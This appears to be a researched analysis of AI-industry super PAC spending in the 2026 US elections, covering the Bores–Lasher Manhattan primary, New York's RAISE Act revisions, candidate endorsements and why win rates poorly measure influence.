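Her two positions are compatible, since a member of Congress can want federal rules and still oppose overriding state ones. But her emphasis changed. In her final statement, as Transformer quotes it, she defended working with the industry and did not repeat her objection to preemption.

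Walrod also said that Leading the Future had given the campaign no money and, as far as he knew, had spent none on it, so there were "no finances to necessarily reject." This was accurate about Leading the Future itself, which leaves advertising to its affiliates, but wrong about the network as a whole, because Think Big had already reported ads for Hoyle. His claim that she had not sought the endorsement is only partly convincing, because she had filled out Build American AI's questionnaire.

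None of this hurt her with primary voters. She had about 77 percent of the vote in early returns, according to *Hoyle headed to rematch with GOP challenger DeSpain* (Maldonado, 2026). Nobody could reasonably credit Think Big with a victory that large. The result also doesn't show that voters approved of the group's help, because the dispute surfaced only days before the primary and many may never have heard of it.

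### The pledge and the organizers' letter

In its April letter, the coalition asked Gottheimer and four other Democrats to disavow their endorsements from Leading the Future. A later campaign, Bleeding the Future, asks every politician to reject Leading the Future in advance. Its organizers previously ran QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists more than 50 participating organizations, including Indivisible, the Sunrise Movement and End Citizens United. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York have signed the pledge. So has Angela Gonzales-Torres, who ran against Jimmy Gomez, one of the five Democrats Leading the Future endorsed in April.

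Markey said that Congress would not find the will to regulate AI unless politicians "reject every penny" from the group and from the "MAGA tech oligarchs who fund it." Those donors may give directly to candidates within legal limits, so refusing their money could leave a campaign with less to spend. The super PAC may not give to candidates directly, so they can reject its support only by saying so publicly. The sign-up form, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, asks supporters to press politicians to condemn the group as well as refuse its funding. The form also calls Leading the Future a $200 million super PAC, well above the $140 million the group has announced.

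The pledge applies only to Leading the Future, which QuitGPT explains is the largest AI super PAC and "the worst of the worst." Foushee could therefore have signed the pledge without giving up any of the support for which Allam criticized her. Markey's statement covers direct donations from Leading the Future's funders, but the pledge, which QuitGPT sums up as a promise to reject the group, does not clearly do so.

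More than 170 Democratic organizers and staff signed a letter against AI super PAC money in September, Axios reported on the 25th. Candidates may find it harder to ignore than a letter from advocacy groups, because they need people like the signers to run their campaigns.

By October, critics of the industry were spending money as well as writing letters. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action had warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced its $1.2 million campaign against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) named them as Gomez and two Republicans, Aaron Flint of Montana and Jay Feely of Arizona. Gomez faced hostile ads partly because of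 his April endorsement.

### Should candidates disavow outside support?

Candidates like Foushee and Hoyle do not legally control independent spending, which is the usual defense of them, and Hoyle's office said it had learned of her endorsement from the group's own announcement. But candidates can still invite or discourage help. Campaigns use a "red box," a passage of public text, to suggest messages to super PACs they may not talk to privately. A candidate who publishes one cannot claim to be just a bystander to the ads that follow. Foushee's website had a red box, and Dayen reported that she had recently changed it to attack the "dark money" behind Allam and to say that Foushee "can't be bought."

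Candidates can also publicly reject a super PAC's support. The group can still back them, but voters learn where the candidates stand. Paul Kendrick, who was running for the Illinois House, told the Chicago Tribune that he did not want the support of a super PAC funded by Meta.

The other main defense is that refusing help leaves a candidate exposed to an opponent's money. Democrats had this argument again in November, after the Democratic National Committee said its 2028 presidential candidates must sign a pledge denouncing super PACs and undisclosed money. Chastain (2026) reported in *Democrats Worried DNC's Super PAC Pledge Could Leave Candidates Defenseless*, for the conservative site Legal Insurrection, that Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, was among those who doubted that candidates could safely sign. Asking all of a party's candidates to sign removes some of the disadvantage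 in a primary, but outside groups can still attack them, and Republicans can still accept help in the general election.

*Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico report that strategists in three of the most competitive House races told Democratic candidates to avoid talking about AI regulation in case technology groups spent heavily against them. Sledge found that AI super PACs then largely stayed out of contested general elections. The strategists may have overestimated the danger. Or their candidates may have kept quiet and given the groups no reason to attack, in which case the threat would have worked without the groups spending any money.

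Accepting the money also has risks, which seem to have grown during the year. After Foushee's primary, the political scientist Chris Cooper told NOTUS that AI money was unlikely to become as toxic among Democrats as money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. By October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll of voters in key states that found the reverse. Fairshake's beneficiaries had an easier time in 2024, which Transformer attributes to few voters caring much about crypto. AI, by contrast, was rising among voters' priorities faster than any other issue tracked by the consultancy Blue Rose Research.

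Refusing super PAC support is riskier in some races than in others. Foushee had a fairly strong case for accepting help, because groups supporting Allam had already spent about $1 million and the result was very close. Hoyle's case was weak, because she was the clear favorite and could have repeated her first statement with little danger of losing.

### Gottheimer's position

Gottheimer's situation resembled Foushee's in February. Both co-chaired the commission, and the Public First network ran ads for both within days. Dayen put the ad buy for Gottheimer at $300,000, less than a fifth of what Jobs and Democracy PAC spent on Foushee. His ad was about AI and asked viewers to call him about a bill, while hers were campaign ads on other subjects. He also had no opponent like Allam, who had money and a local data center dispute to help her make the support an issue.

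After April, Gottheimer had more in common with Hoyle, because Leading the Future had endorsed both of them even though both had objected to overriding state AI laws. Hoyle tried to explain herself, which attracted more attention. Gottheimer does not appear to have commented, and Menendez did not comment either when Transformer asked about his own endorsement. Gottheimer would not have lost any advertising by rejecting the group, since its network reported buying none for him, but he might have annoyed some of the technology investors who were giving directly to his campaign.

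## The Manhattan primary where the two networks opposed each other

Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer, who was calling for mandatory federal rules on AI, while its network spent $8.16 million to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, had sponsored one of the first state laws on the safety of advanced AI, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Public First network spent $13.16 million to support him. As of late June, this was the only race the two sides had fought over, according to Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

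Bores entered the race in October 2025 to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th district. The district covers midtown and upper Manhattan and is so Democratic that the June 23 primary would in effect choose its next representative. Nadler endorsed Micah Lasher, an Assembly member who had worked for him, according to Fortune (2026). The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, and George Conway, a prominent critic of Trump.

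### The RAISE Act and how Hochul weakened it

The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train the most powerful AI models. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required these companies to write a safety plan before releasing a model, publish the plan with sensitive parts removed, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

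The company also could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through crimes that a model committed without meaningful human involvement. The ban on release was the most demanding part of the bill. The state attorney general could ask a court to enforce it with an order as well as a fine.

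On December 9, Governor Kathy Hochul sent the bill back with its text replaced by language nearly identical to the California law SB 53 (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025)). Technology lobbyists had asked for this, arguing that state laws should match so companies know what to expect (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)). The sponsors won back a few provisions, and Hochul signed the bill on December 19 on the condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes the next year. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026.

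| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the March 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but a duty to publish how the company assesses and handles catastrophic risks |
| Theft of a model | Company must report it if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Company must report it if it leads to death or injury |
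| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The change in which companies the law covers matters because many AI developers raise large sums from investors but earn little. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) noted that the original test would also have covered developers in China, which tend to have lower revenue. The change to the theft provision drew less attention but is also large. If someone stole a powerful model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the original bill could have required a report, while the final law does not.

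Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the changes also removed whistleblower protections and an annual independent audit. The bill legislators passed contained neither, so those provisions may come from an earlier draft.

The sponsors did get some things that California's law lacks. New York's law requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most such incidents in California. The final text published by the New York State Senate also requires large developers to file a statement naming their major owners, and it creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Bores said the result proved that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety." He has a point, but without the release ban, New York's law mostly requires companies to disclose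 how they manage risk and to follow their own plans. It takes effect in January 2027.

### Why Leading the Future still opposed him

Vlasto has cited the final RAISE Act as evidence that Leading the Future can accept a state law. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) write in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that the group "acceded" to it, which suggests less enthusiasm. Either position is consistent with the group's complaint about a patchwork of state rules, since a company that already complies with California's law has to change relatively little to comply with New York's.

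Leading the Future had chosen Bores as its first target before the law took that form. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) responded to the news on November 17, 2025, a month before Hochul signed the bill. Common Dreams reported that Leading the Future accused Bores of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the American industry. The super PAC's first ads began the week Hochul sent back her rewrite, so they may have been meant to influence her as well as the primary.

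That can't explain most of the spending. The industry had spent a little over $2.4 million on the campaign against Bores by early April, when the weaker version of the RAISE Act was final. About 70 percent of the network's eventual total came later.

Leading the Future says it opposed Bores because Congress should take the lead on AI and his views are extreme. Preferring federal law is, on its own, an odd reason to keep someone out of Congress, so the group must have objected to the kind of federal law Bores would write. Gottheimer also wanted mandatory rules, but he had only made statements, while Bores had got a strict bill through a legislature against the industry's wishes and might have done it again.

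The group also argued that Bores was Anthropic's candidate. Vlasto told Brown and colleagues that his side had predicted "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and groups it funds would spend millions on Bores. On the day of the vote, Leading the Future told Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war. But Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported the Public First network's first $450,000 for Bores on February 19, when Leading the Future's side had already spent $1.1 million against him.

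Kovacevich makes a better version of the argument. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic hadn't supported state AI laws, including California's. By his account, Anthropic's opponents started the campaign spending in response to a policy fight that Anthropic began.

Public First's leaders and donors described their spending as a defense of candidates under attack. Carson denied that his group was Anthropic's tool, saying it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. He called the race a contest between "two philosophical movements," each with wealthy supporters. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates," although OpenAI itself had not given to Leading the Future. Schlossberg told voters that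 Bores was caught in a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The Palantir ad

Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on its first ad, in December. The ad argued that AI laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules," according to WYSU. In January, Think Big switched to immigration.

The group had soon spent $326,000 on the second ad, which attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator says, according to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. The ad also claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from building and selling technology for ICE.

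Bores sent Think Big and the television stations a cease-and-desist letter calling the claims false and defamatory. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported that his time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract, but that he said he had never worked on it. His campaign said that a 2018 patent bearing his name was for software that the Justice Department used to read banks' loan records. He also said he had declined to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract and had left Palantir over ICE.

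The public evidence supports only the claim that Bores worked for a company while it had a contract with ICE, which is weaker than the claim in the ad. Vlasto responded by demanding that Bores disclose which products he had worked on and whether ICE had used them, which suggests that Vlasto had no proof. Bores's account also has a weakness, because City & State (2026) found that people inside and outside Palantir were calling for an end to the contract well before he left, and he said little about how he had objected while he was there.

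Bores accused the group of hypocrisy because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale backs it. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had donated to American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, not to Think Big. The filings confirm this, but the two affiliates share leaders and a main donor, so the distinction would reassure few voters.

### Ads that leave out AI

Think Big changed the subject because an ad telling New Yorkers that Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act could well have helped him. A June 2025 poll that Janssen cites found that 84 percent of them supported the act. Immigration enforcement was a much better subject for an attack. City & State expected the primary to depend on how candidates would fight Trump's agenda, and federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, where Lasher traveled that weekend to join the protests.

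The networks did much the same in Texas, where their ads were mostly positive. American Mission spent about $372,000 airing its "MAGA warrior" ad for Chris Gober, in which the closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment that would "defeat China." An ad for another Republican, Jessica Steinmann, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation," support the police and make life more affordable. The Texas Tribune connected the ads' avoidance of AI to polls showing that most voters are skeptical of it and don't want data centers near them.

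AI's unpopularity explains why an industry group would avoid the subject, but it should help candidates who want to regulate AI. The Public First network, which also avoided the subject in Texas and North Carolina, probably did so because few people vote on it. Blue Rose Research, the consultancy that found AI rising faster than any other issue, still ranked it only 29th of 39 in importance, Rogelberg reported. A group with 30 seconds to win over a primary voter will usually do better with one of the 28 issues ranked above it.

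The practice makes it hard for voters to tell from the ads which network wants stricter AI rules, and knowing the candidates' positions does not always help. In Texas, the Public First network spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Republican who told the Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and looked forward to turning Trump's AI framework into law. Build American AI, on the other side, was promoting the same framework.

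It also makes election results a poor measure of opinion about AI. Any votes Bores lost because of the Palantir ad came from people who oppose ICE, many of whom probably liked his AI law.

### What the two sides spent

Spending grew quickly in the last two months. By June 17, Leading the Future's side had spent $7.6 million against Bores, and groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for him, according to Brown and colleagues. The two networks' final totals were $8.16 million against him and $13.16 million for him, which add up to the $21.3 million that Sledge found in federal records. That was about 42 percent of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all of the year's congressional primaries.

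Some published totals are higher because they include other groups that supported Bores. Rogelberg's $27 million consists of about $8 million against him, which is the same Leading the Future money, and $19 million for him. The $19 million is almost $6 million more than the Public First network spent. You Can Push Back, a super PAC that Larsen started, spent $3.3 million of the difference, and smaller committees that Rogelberg does not itemize spent the other $2.5 million or so.

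WYSU reports that AI and tech groups spent more than $29 million in total, including more than $23 million from groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The $23 million figure is nearly $2 million more than the two networks' combined spending, so it probably includes at least one committee outside the Public First network. That would explain most of the gap between WYSU's total and Rogelberg's.

Both sides gave figures for their opponents' spending that were higher than the reported amounts. Leading the Future said that five "dark-money super PACs" had spent $21 million for Bores, about $2 million more than Rogelberg counted. The term "dark-money" is only partly fair, because super PACs name their donors, although one of those donors was the nonprofit Public First Action. Bores said on election night that the "AI oligarchs" had spent over $10 million to make an example of the race. He had earlier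 said they pledged $10 million, and the network's reported spending was less than that.

These totals exclude the main outside money behind the winner, Lasher. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg, for whom Lasher had once worked, gave $10 million to support him. That money must have gone to an outside group, since the law limits donations to candidates. Adding it to the $8 million spent against Bores gives about $18 million, close to the $19 million that outside groups spent to elect Bores. So although AI groups spent far more for Bores than against him, he may not have had much of an advantage in outside money overall.

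### The result

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second and Schlossberg a distant third. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," Lasher told the two AI companies in his victory speech.

Accounts differ on whether this was a near upset. Rogelberg wrote that Lasher had been the favorite, while Gizmodo (2026) reported on the day of the vote that the latest polls showed the two men tied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, put the final margin at a few thousand votes.

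Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly. He also supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Carson said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that his own side would win either way.

### A warning to other legislators?

Alyssa Cass, a strategist for Bores, told Janssen that the industry wanted members of Congress to see "complete political destruction" as the consequence of regulating it. Kovacevich interpreted the strategy similarly but more narrowly, as targeting politicians who lead a push for regulation without the industry's input.

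The treatment of Lasher supports Kovacevich's version, because Lasher backed the same law and Leading the Future did not target him. A state legislator who watched the race could reasonably conclude that voting for an AI safety bill, or even cosponsoring it, is safe, but that being its main author is dangerous. Deterring main authors might still help the industry a lot, because a difficult bill needs someone willing to write and defend it.

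There is some evidence that Democrats were intimidated. Bores wrote before the primary that party leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI, and Politico later reported that strategists in three such races had given this advice. But both accounts concern what candidates say in campaigns, and neither shows that anyone dropped a bill. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won his state Senate contest the day Bores lost. The White House had pressed him to give up an AI transparency bill, and he had spent months criticizing AI super PACs. He said he would keep working on the issue.

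### Or wasted money?

If Leading the Future spent $8.16 million to change how Manhattan's representative votes on AI, it got almost nothing for the money, because the winner, like Bores, is likely to support strict rules. The Public First network also got little for its $13.16 million. Bores was the only candidate it had backed who had lost by July, according to a CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Kovacevich thought the network had missed the chance to boast of electing a champion of regulation.

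The two candidates did differ, though. Bores had technical training, had negotiated the details of an AI law with a governor, and would have been the best-known AI specialist among the new members of Congress. Lasher may vote the same way without specializing in AI. That difference could be worth money to an industry that worries about who drafts the next bill, but $8 million is a lot to pay when a first-term member has so little power.

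### The backlash

Calvin argued that the attacks made Bores a serious candidate. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him close to winning a seat in Congress. Bores thanked the group in November for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation.

The timing partly supports this. In late January, City & State was already describing Bores and Lasher as the frontrunners in a field of nearly a dozen, although Think Big had spent less than $450,000. Its ads can hardly have made him famous, but the news that AI billionaires had singled him out might have. Bores could also have been rising for other reasons, and his later support was partly due to the $19 million his allies spent.

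The effect on fundraising is easier to see. Larsen said he gave because of the threats against candidates, and Public First's leaders credited a similar backlash for the $20 million their nonprofit raised in late June. Some of the money for Bores would have come anyway, since Public First existed to support people like him. But it is hard to believe its network would have put more than $13 million into a primary between two supporters of the RAISE Act if Leading the Future had stayed out.

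The backlash was therefore probably real, but it brought in more money than votes, and Bores still lost. No one can rule out that he lost because of the attacks, since the margin was only a few thousand votes and a harsh ad about ICE could have mattered that much in Manhattan. Calvin thought it telling that Leading the Future did not celebrate. When Axios asked about the loss, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails." He may have doubted that his group deserved the credit or seen no reason to cheer for Lasher.

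The group's later actions are better evidence of how it judged the campaign. Bores remained the only candidate its network reported spending money to defeat, and the $8.16 million was more than a fifth of the network's reported spending on races by December. Sledge suggested that this primary may have pushed the industry out of public view before the autumn, when both networks largely avoided close races.

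## How the backed candidates fared in November 2026

### Gottheimer's primary and general election

Gottheimer won both of his 2026 elections easily. He ran unopposed in the Democratic primary on June 2 and received 38,077 votes. On November 3 he won the general election with 172,794 votes (62.6 percent). Sean Kirrane, the Republican, received 95,039 votes (34.4 percent), and Adam Rueda, a minor-party candidate, received the other 3 percent. By mid-October Kirrane had raised about $104,000 and had $196 left, while Gottheimer had $13.5 million left.

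The district is more closely divided than that result suggests. In 2024 the Democratic presidential candidate carried it by 1.5 points, while Gottheimer won by 11, according to Inside Elections' *New Jersey 5th District*. His margin grew to 28 points in 2026, largely because of a statewide swing toward Democrats. The party's share of New Jersey's House vote rose by 11 points, and it defeated two of the state's three Republican members.

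Gottheimer's vote share rose by 8 points, slightly less than his party's. This is weak evidence that attention from either network lost him votes. He ran nearly five points ahead of the presidential ticket in 2024, so he had probably already won over many of the voters that other Democrats gained in 2026. Also, Public First Action's ad aired eight months before the election, and Leading the Future's network reported no spending on him.

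### The other four Democrats endorsed in April

Jimmy Gomez, one of the four other Democrats whom Leading the Future endorsed in April, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a 31-year-old democratic socialist and fellow Democrat. California's primary sends the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party. Gonzales-Torres led 59.2 percent to 40.8 percent in the count released on November 4, the day Gomez conceded, according to *31-Year-Old Democratic Socialist Defeats Rep. Jimmy Gomez* (2026).

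Gomez led a field of six in June with 46.1 percent of the vote to 30.6 percent for Gonzales-Torres, according to the California Secretary of State's *U.S. House of Representatives District 34* (2026). His share fell in November even though four of his opponents were no longer in the race.

The most obvious explanation for the incumbent's defeat is a scandal. On August 17, the House ethics committee announced that it was reviewing allegations of sexual misconduct against him. *Newcomer Gonzales-Torres defeats incumbent in California's 34th Congressional District race* (Rynning, 2026) pointed to the allegations and to the incumbent's close alliance with Eric Swalwell, a disgraced former congressman.

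Gomez's ties to the AI industry may have added to his troubles. Guardrails Alliance included him in its October campaign against candidates backed by Leading the Future, and Gonzales-Torres had signed the pledge to reject that group. She said she was running to get big money out of politics, but also because of immigration and the cost of living, among other issues, and a few weeks of ads about AI can't explain a margin as large as 18 points.

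The national swing can't explain the result, because both candidates were Democrats. Werner (2026), in *Meet the L.A. Democratic Socialist Heading to Congress*, noted that the election left the rest of the Los Angeles delegation nearly unchanged.

Yvette Clarke, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam faced much less risk of losing. None of them ran in the 16 competitive races where Molly White found spending by AI or crypto industry super PACs. Ritchie Torres and Rob Menendez, two of the Democrats endorsed in May, won in November.

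### A quiet autumn

The two networks had done most of their spending by the end of the primaries. By late October, Leading the Future's network had spent about $7.4 million on general elections and Public First's about $1.1 million, compared with the $50.7 million Sledge counted for the two in the primaries. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending, or roughly $3 million, had gone to contested general elections.

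Sledge's interviewees attributed this restraint to public hostility. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." That may be right, but a bipartisan network has another reason to avoid close general elections. It can help a friendly Democrat in a primary without hurting Republicans, but spending in a close general election means helping one party defeat the other, and control of Congress was at stake in 2026.

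This second reason also has limits, because the crypto industry's Fairshake supports both parties too and still spent heavily to defeat a Democrat in Ohio. An industry can take that risk more easily if it expects voters to ignore its cause than if its money might become a campaign issue.

In September, Leading the Future endorsed Democrats for the general election for the first time, but its largest sum went to Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The day before, White put the figure at nearly $4.1 million, including money spent in Graham's primary runoff.

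Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Building the Future, one of the two super PACs that backed Graham, supports candidates who favor data centers.

Leading the Future's network spent about $10 million on the general election, Stan reported, citing WIRED. That was a little over a quarter of the $37.6 million the network had reported spending on all races by December. Most of the general election money went to safe seats.

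### Separating AI money from crypto money

The best-known summary of the results, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), counts crypto and AI super PACs together. In this race-by-race account from the morning after the vote, the side they backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

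In *Election results*, White explains that she counts a race as competitive if independent raters called it a toss-up or said it only leaned toward one party. She treats races with a clear or likely favorite separately. Her tracker records whether the candidate a super PAC supported won, or the candidate it opposed lost. It does not estimate how many votes the spending changed.

Crypto groups supplied $170 million of the $250 million, and AI groups about $79 million, spread over 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the $74.7 million in losses came from the Ohio Senate race, where the crypto industry spent more than $64 million against Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won his bid to return to the Senate.

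The table shows the AI money in the competitive races that White had results for. It includes some money from the primaries.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Lost in November |
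| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary; $612,000 against her in the general election | Lost in November |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in his primary | Rutinel won |
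| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | Won |

In the six races at the top of the table, AI groups spent about $7 million on losing candidates. That is less than a tenth of White's combined figure for AI and crypto, so her total mostly reflects the poor result of crypto's largest investment.

The AI money also came from groups that disagree with each other. Leading the Future's network supported Graham and Buckhout, while Public First's network supported Marques and Ricketts and opposed Evans. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside both networks, backed Rogers, Collins, Hinson and Marshall, all of whom lost. In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance paid for the ads against Buckhout after Leading the Future had helped her win the nomination. Her defeat was a loss for the industry but a success for Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for AI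 regulation, so "AI lost" would be an incomplete summary of the results.

When White published her list, four competitive races were still uncalled, including Gomez's and the Montana race in which Leading the Future's Republican affiliate had spent $590,428 supporting Aaron Flint.

### How the two networks described the results

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," Stan reported. That description fits South Carolina, where Leading the Future took its largest risk and lost, but it is less convincing for the election as a whole. Most of the candidates Leading the Future supported were in safe seats, and a Republican can lose a Senate race for many reasons unrelated to AI regulation.

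Public First's record was also mixed. Evans's defeat in Colorado was a clear success for the network, but Marques lost in an Alabama district that Republicans had redrawn in their favor. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either side lost. This weakens any claim by Public First that the results were a judgment on its rival alone.

Leading the Future had set itself a different standard in July, when its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the group's money would let it "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." By that standard, a safe incumbent who wins by 40 points counts as much as a challenger who wins by one, and the defeat in South Carolina matters less than the number of friendly members who take office in January.

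Sam Altman was more negative. According to Stan, he had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, where the donor Greg Brockman is president.

### Why a win rate says little about influence

By early July, 25 of 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries. CNBC reported that only one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. The other two races were undecided, so the group's candidates had won 96 percent of the decided races.

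Public First had backed candidates in 11 races by then and lost only in Manhattan, a win rate of 91 percent. The two networks wanted different AI laws, yet both won nearly everywhere, which suggests that their records reflect a preference for likely winners more than support for their policies.

A group can produce such a record without persuading any voters. If it backs 26 candidates who each already have a 95 percent chance of winning, it should expect about 25 victories. Detecting any effect would require knowing each candidate's chance of winning before the group spent money, then checking whether its candidates won more often than those odds predicted.

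Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake. Both spend mainly in the primary of the party likely to win the seat, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections*. Much of a backed candidate's chance of winning in November therefore comes from the choice of race, before any ad runs.

Crypto's other political groups have also favored likely winners. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase, endorsed candidates in 2024, and White found that 82 percent of them had at least a 75 percent chance of winning. Of the 39 candidates, 32 were incumbents.

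Fairshake's 2026 record shows how much the choice of races can matter. A spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided the races by how close they had been expected to be:

| Type of race | Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100 percent |
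| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56 percent |
| Total | 92 | 84 | 91 percent |

White's total differs slightly from Fairshake's, but not enough to affect the comparison. Fairshake's overall rate was high because its candidates were expected to win four-fifths of its races. If it had divided its 92 races evenly between favorites and close contests, and won each kind as often as it actually did, its overall rate would have been 78 percent, even though it would have been no better or worse at winning elections.

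Counting races also gives small and large expenditures equal weight. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million supporting candidates who lost. Of the four competitive general elections it entered, it won only the one in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million opposing the independent Dan Osborn. Its other successes in close races must have come in primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can plausibly matter more.

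Even the 56 percent win rate in competitive races doesn't measure influence. Some of those ten winners would have won without help, and some of the eight losers may have come closer because of Fairshake's money. A group that entered only races where its candidates were behind might lose most of them and still change more votes than one that won every race.

Gottheimer's race shows that a backed candidate's victory can mean little. Tech Influence Watch, White's tracker, normally counts an industry's goal as achieved when a candidate the industry supported wins. Fairshake's Democratic affiliate spent $512,385 supporting Gottheimer, so his 28-point victory over an opponent with $196 in the bank counts. Leading the Future could also count him as a successful endorsement, although its network spent nothing on him. Gomez was a failed endorsement, but he would not appear in a win rate based on spending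 because the network had reported none for him either.

A super PAC with a poor record may still have influence. Members in safe seats may welcome its support, and they stay in Congress long enough to become committee chairs. The industry may care less about who wins than about how winners behave afterwards. Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat in 2024, and White argues that politicians have much less reason to fear Fairshake now that Brown has won back a Senate seat despite the $64 million.

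The two Ohio elections are useful to compare because they involved the same Democrat, state and industry. Brown lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a good year for Democrats, which suggests that the political climate mattered more than the crypto industry's money. However, he faced different opponents, and the money could still have affected his margin both times.

### Did hostility to AI change the results?

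After the election, Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' opposition to data centers had helped shape key races and that super PACs favoring the AI industry had struggled to turn money into victories.

The strongest evidence for a backlash is that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night, according to Stan. These votes are easier to interpret than the House and Senate results because the measures carried no party label, so a Republican who opposed a local data center could vote against it without helping a Democrat.

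The votes on data centers show that the projects were unpopular where voters had a direct say, but not that candidates elsewhere lost because AI companies supported them. People can object to a data center because of its noise, or its effect on water supplies and electricity bills, and have no opinion about whether federal AI law should override state law. Places that held these votes probably also had unusually active opponents of data centers.

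Polls from earlier in the year also suggested that many voters who disliked AI would not base their vote on it. In March, an NBC News poll found that 46 percent of respondents had a negative view of AI and 26 percent a positive one. But Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters. In July, Axios wrote that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The issue could have become more important to voters by November, especially where a data center was planned nearby.

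The national swing toward Democrats explains much more of the outcome. Democrats won control of Congress, and *Accidental winners from the midterm elections* (Quarshie, 2026) reported that they had taken House districts Trump carried by double digits in 2024. Any group that supported Republicans in close races that year was likely to lose most of those races.

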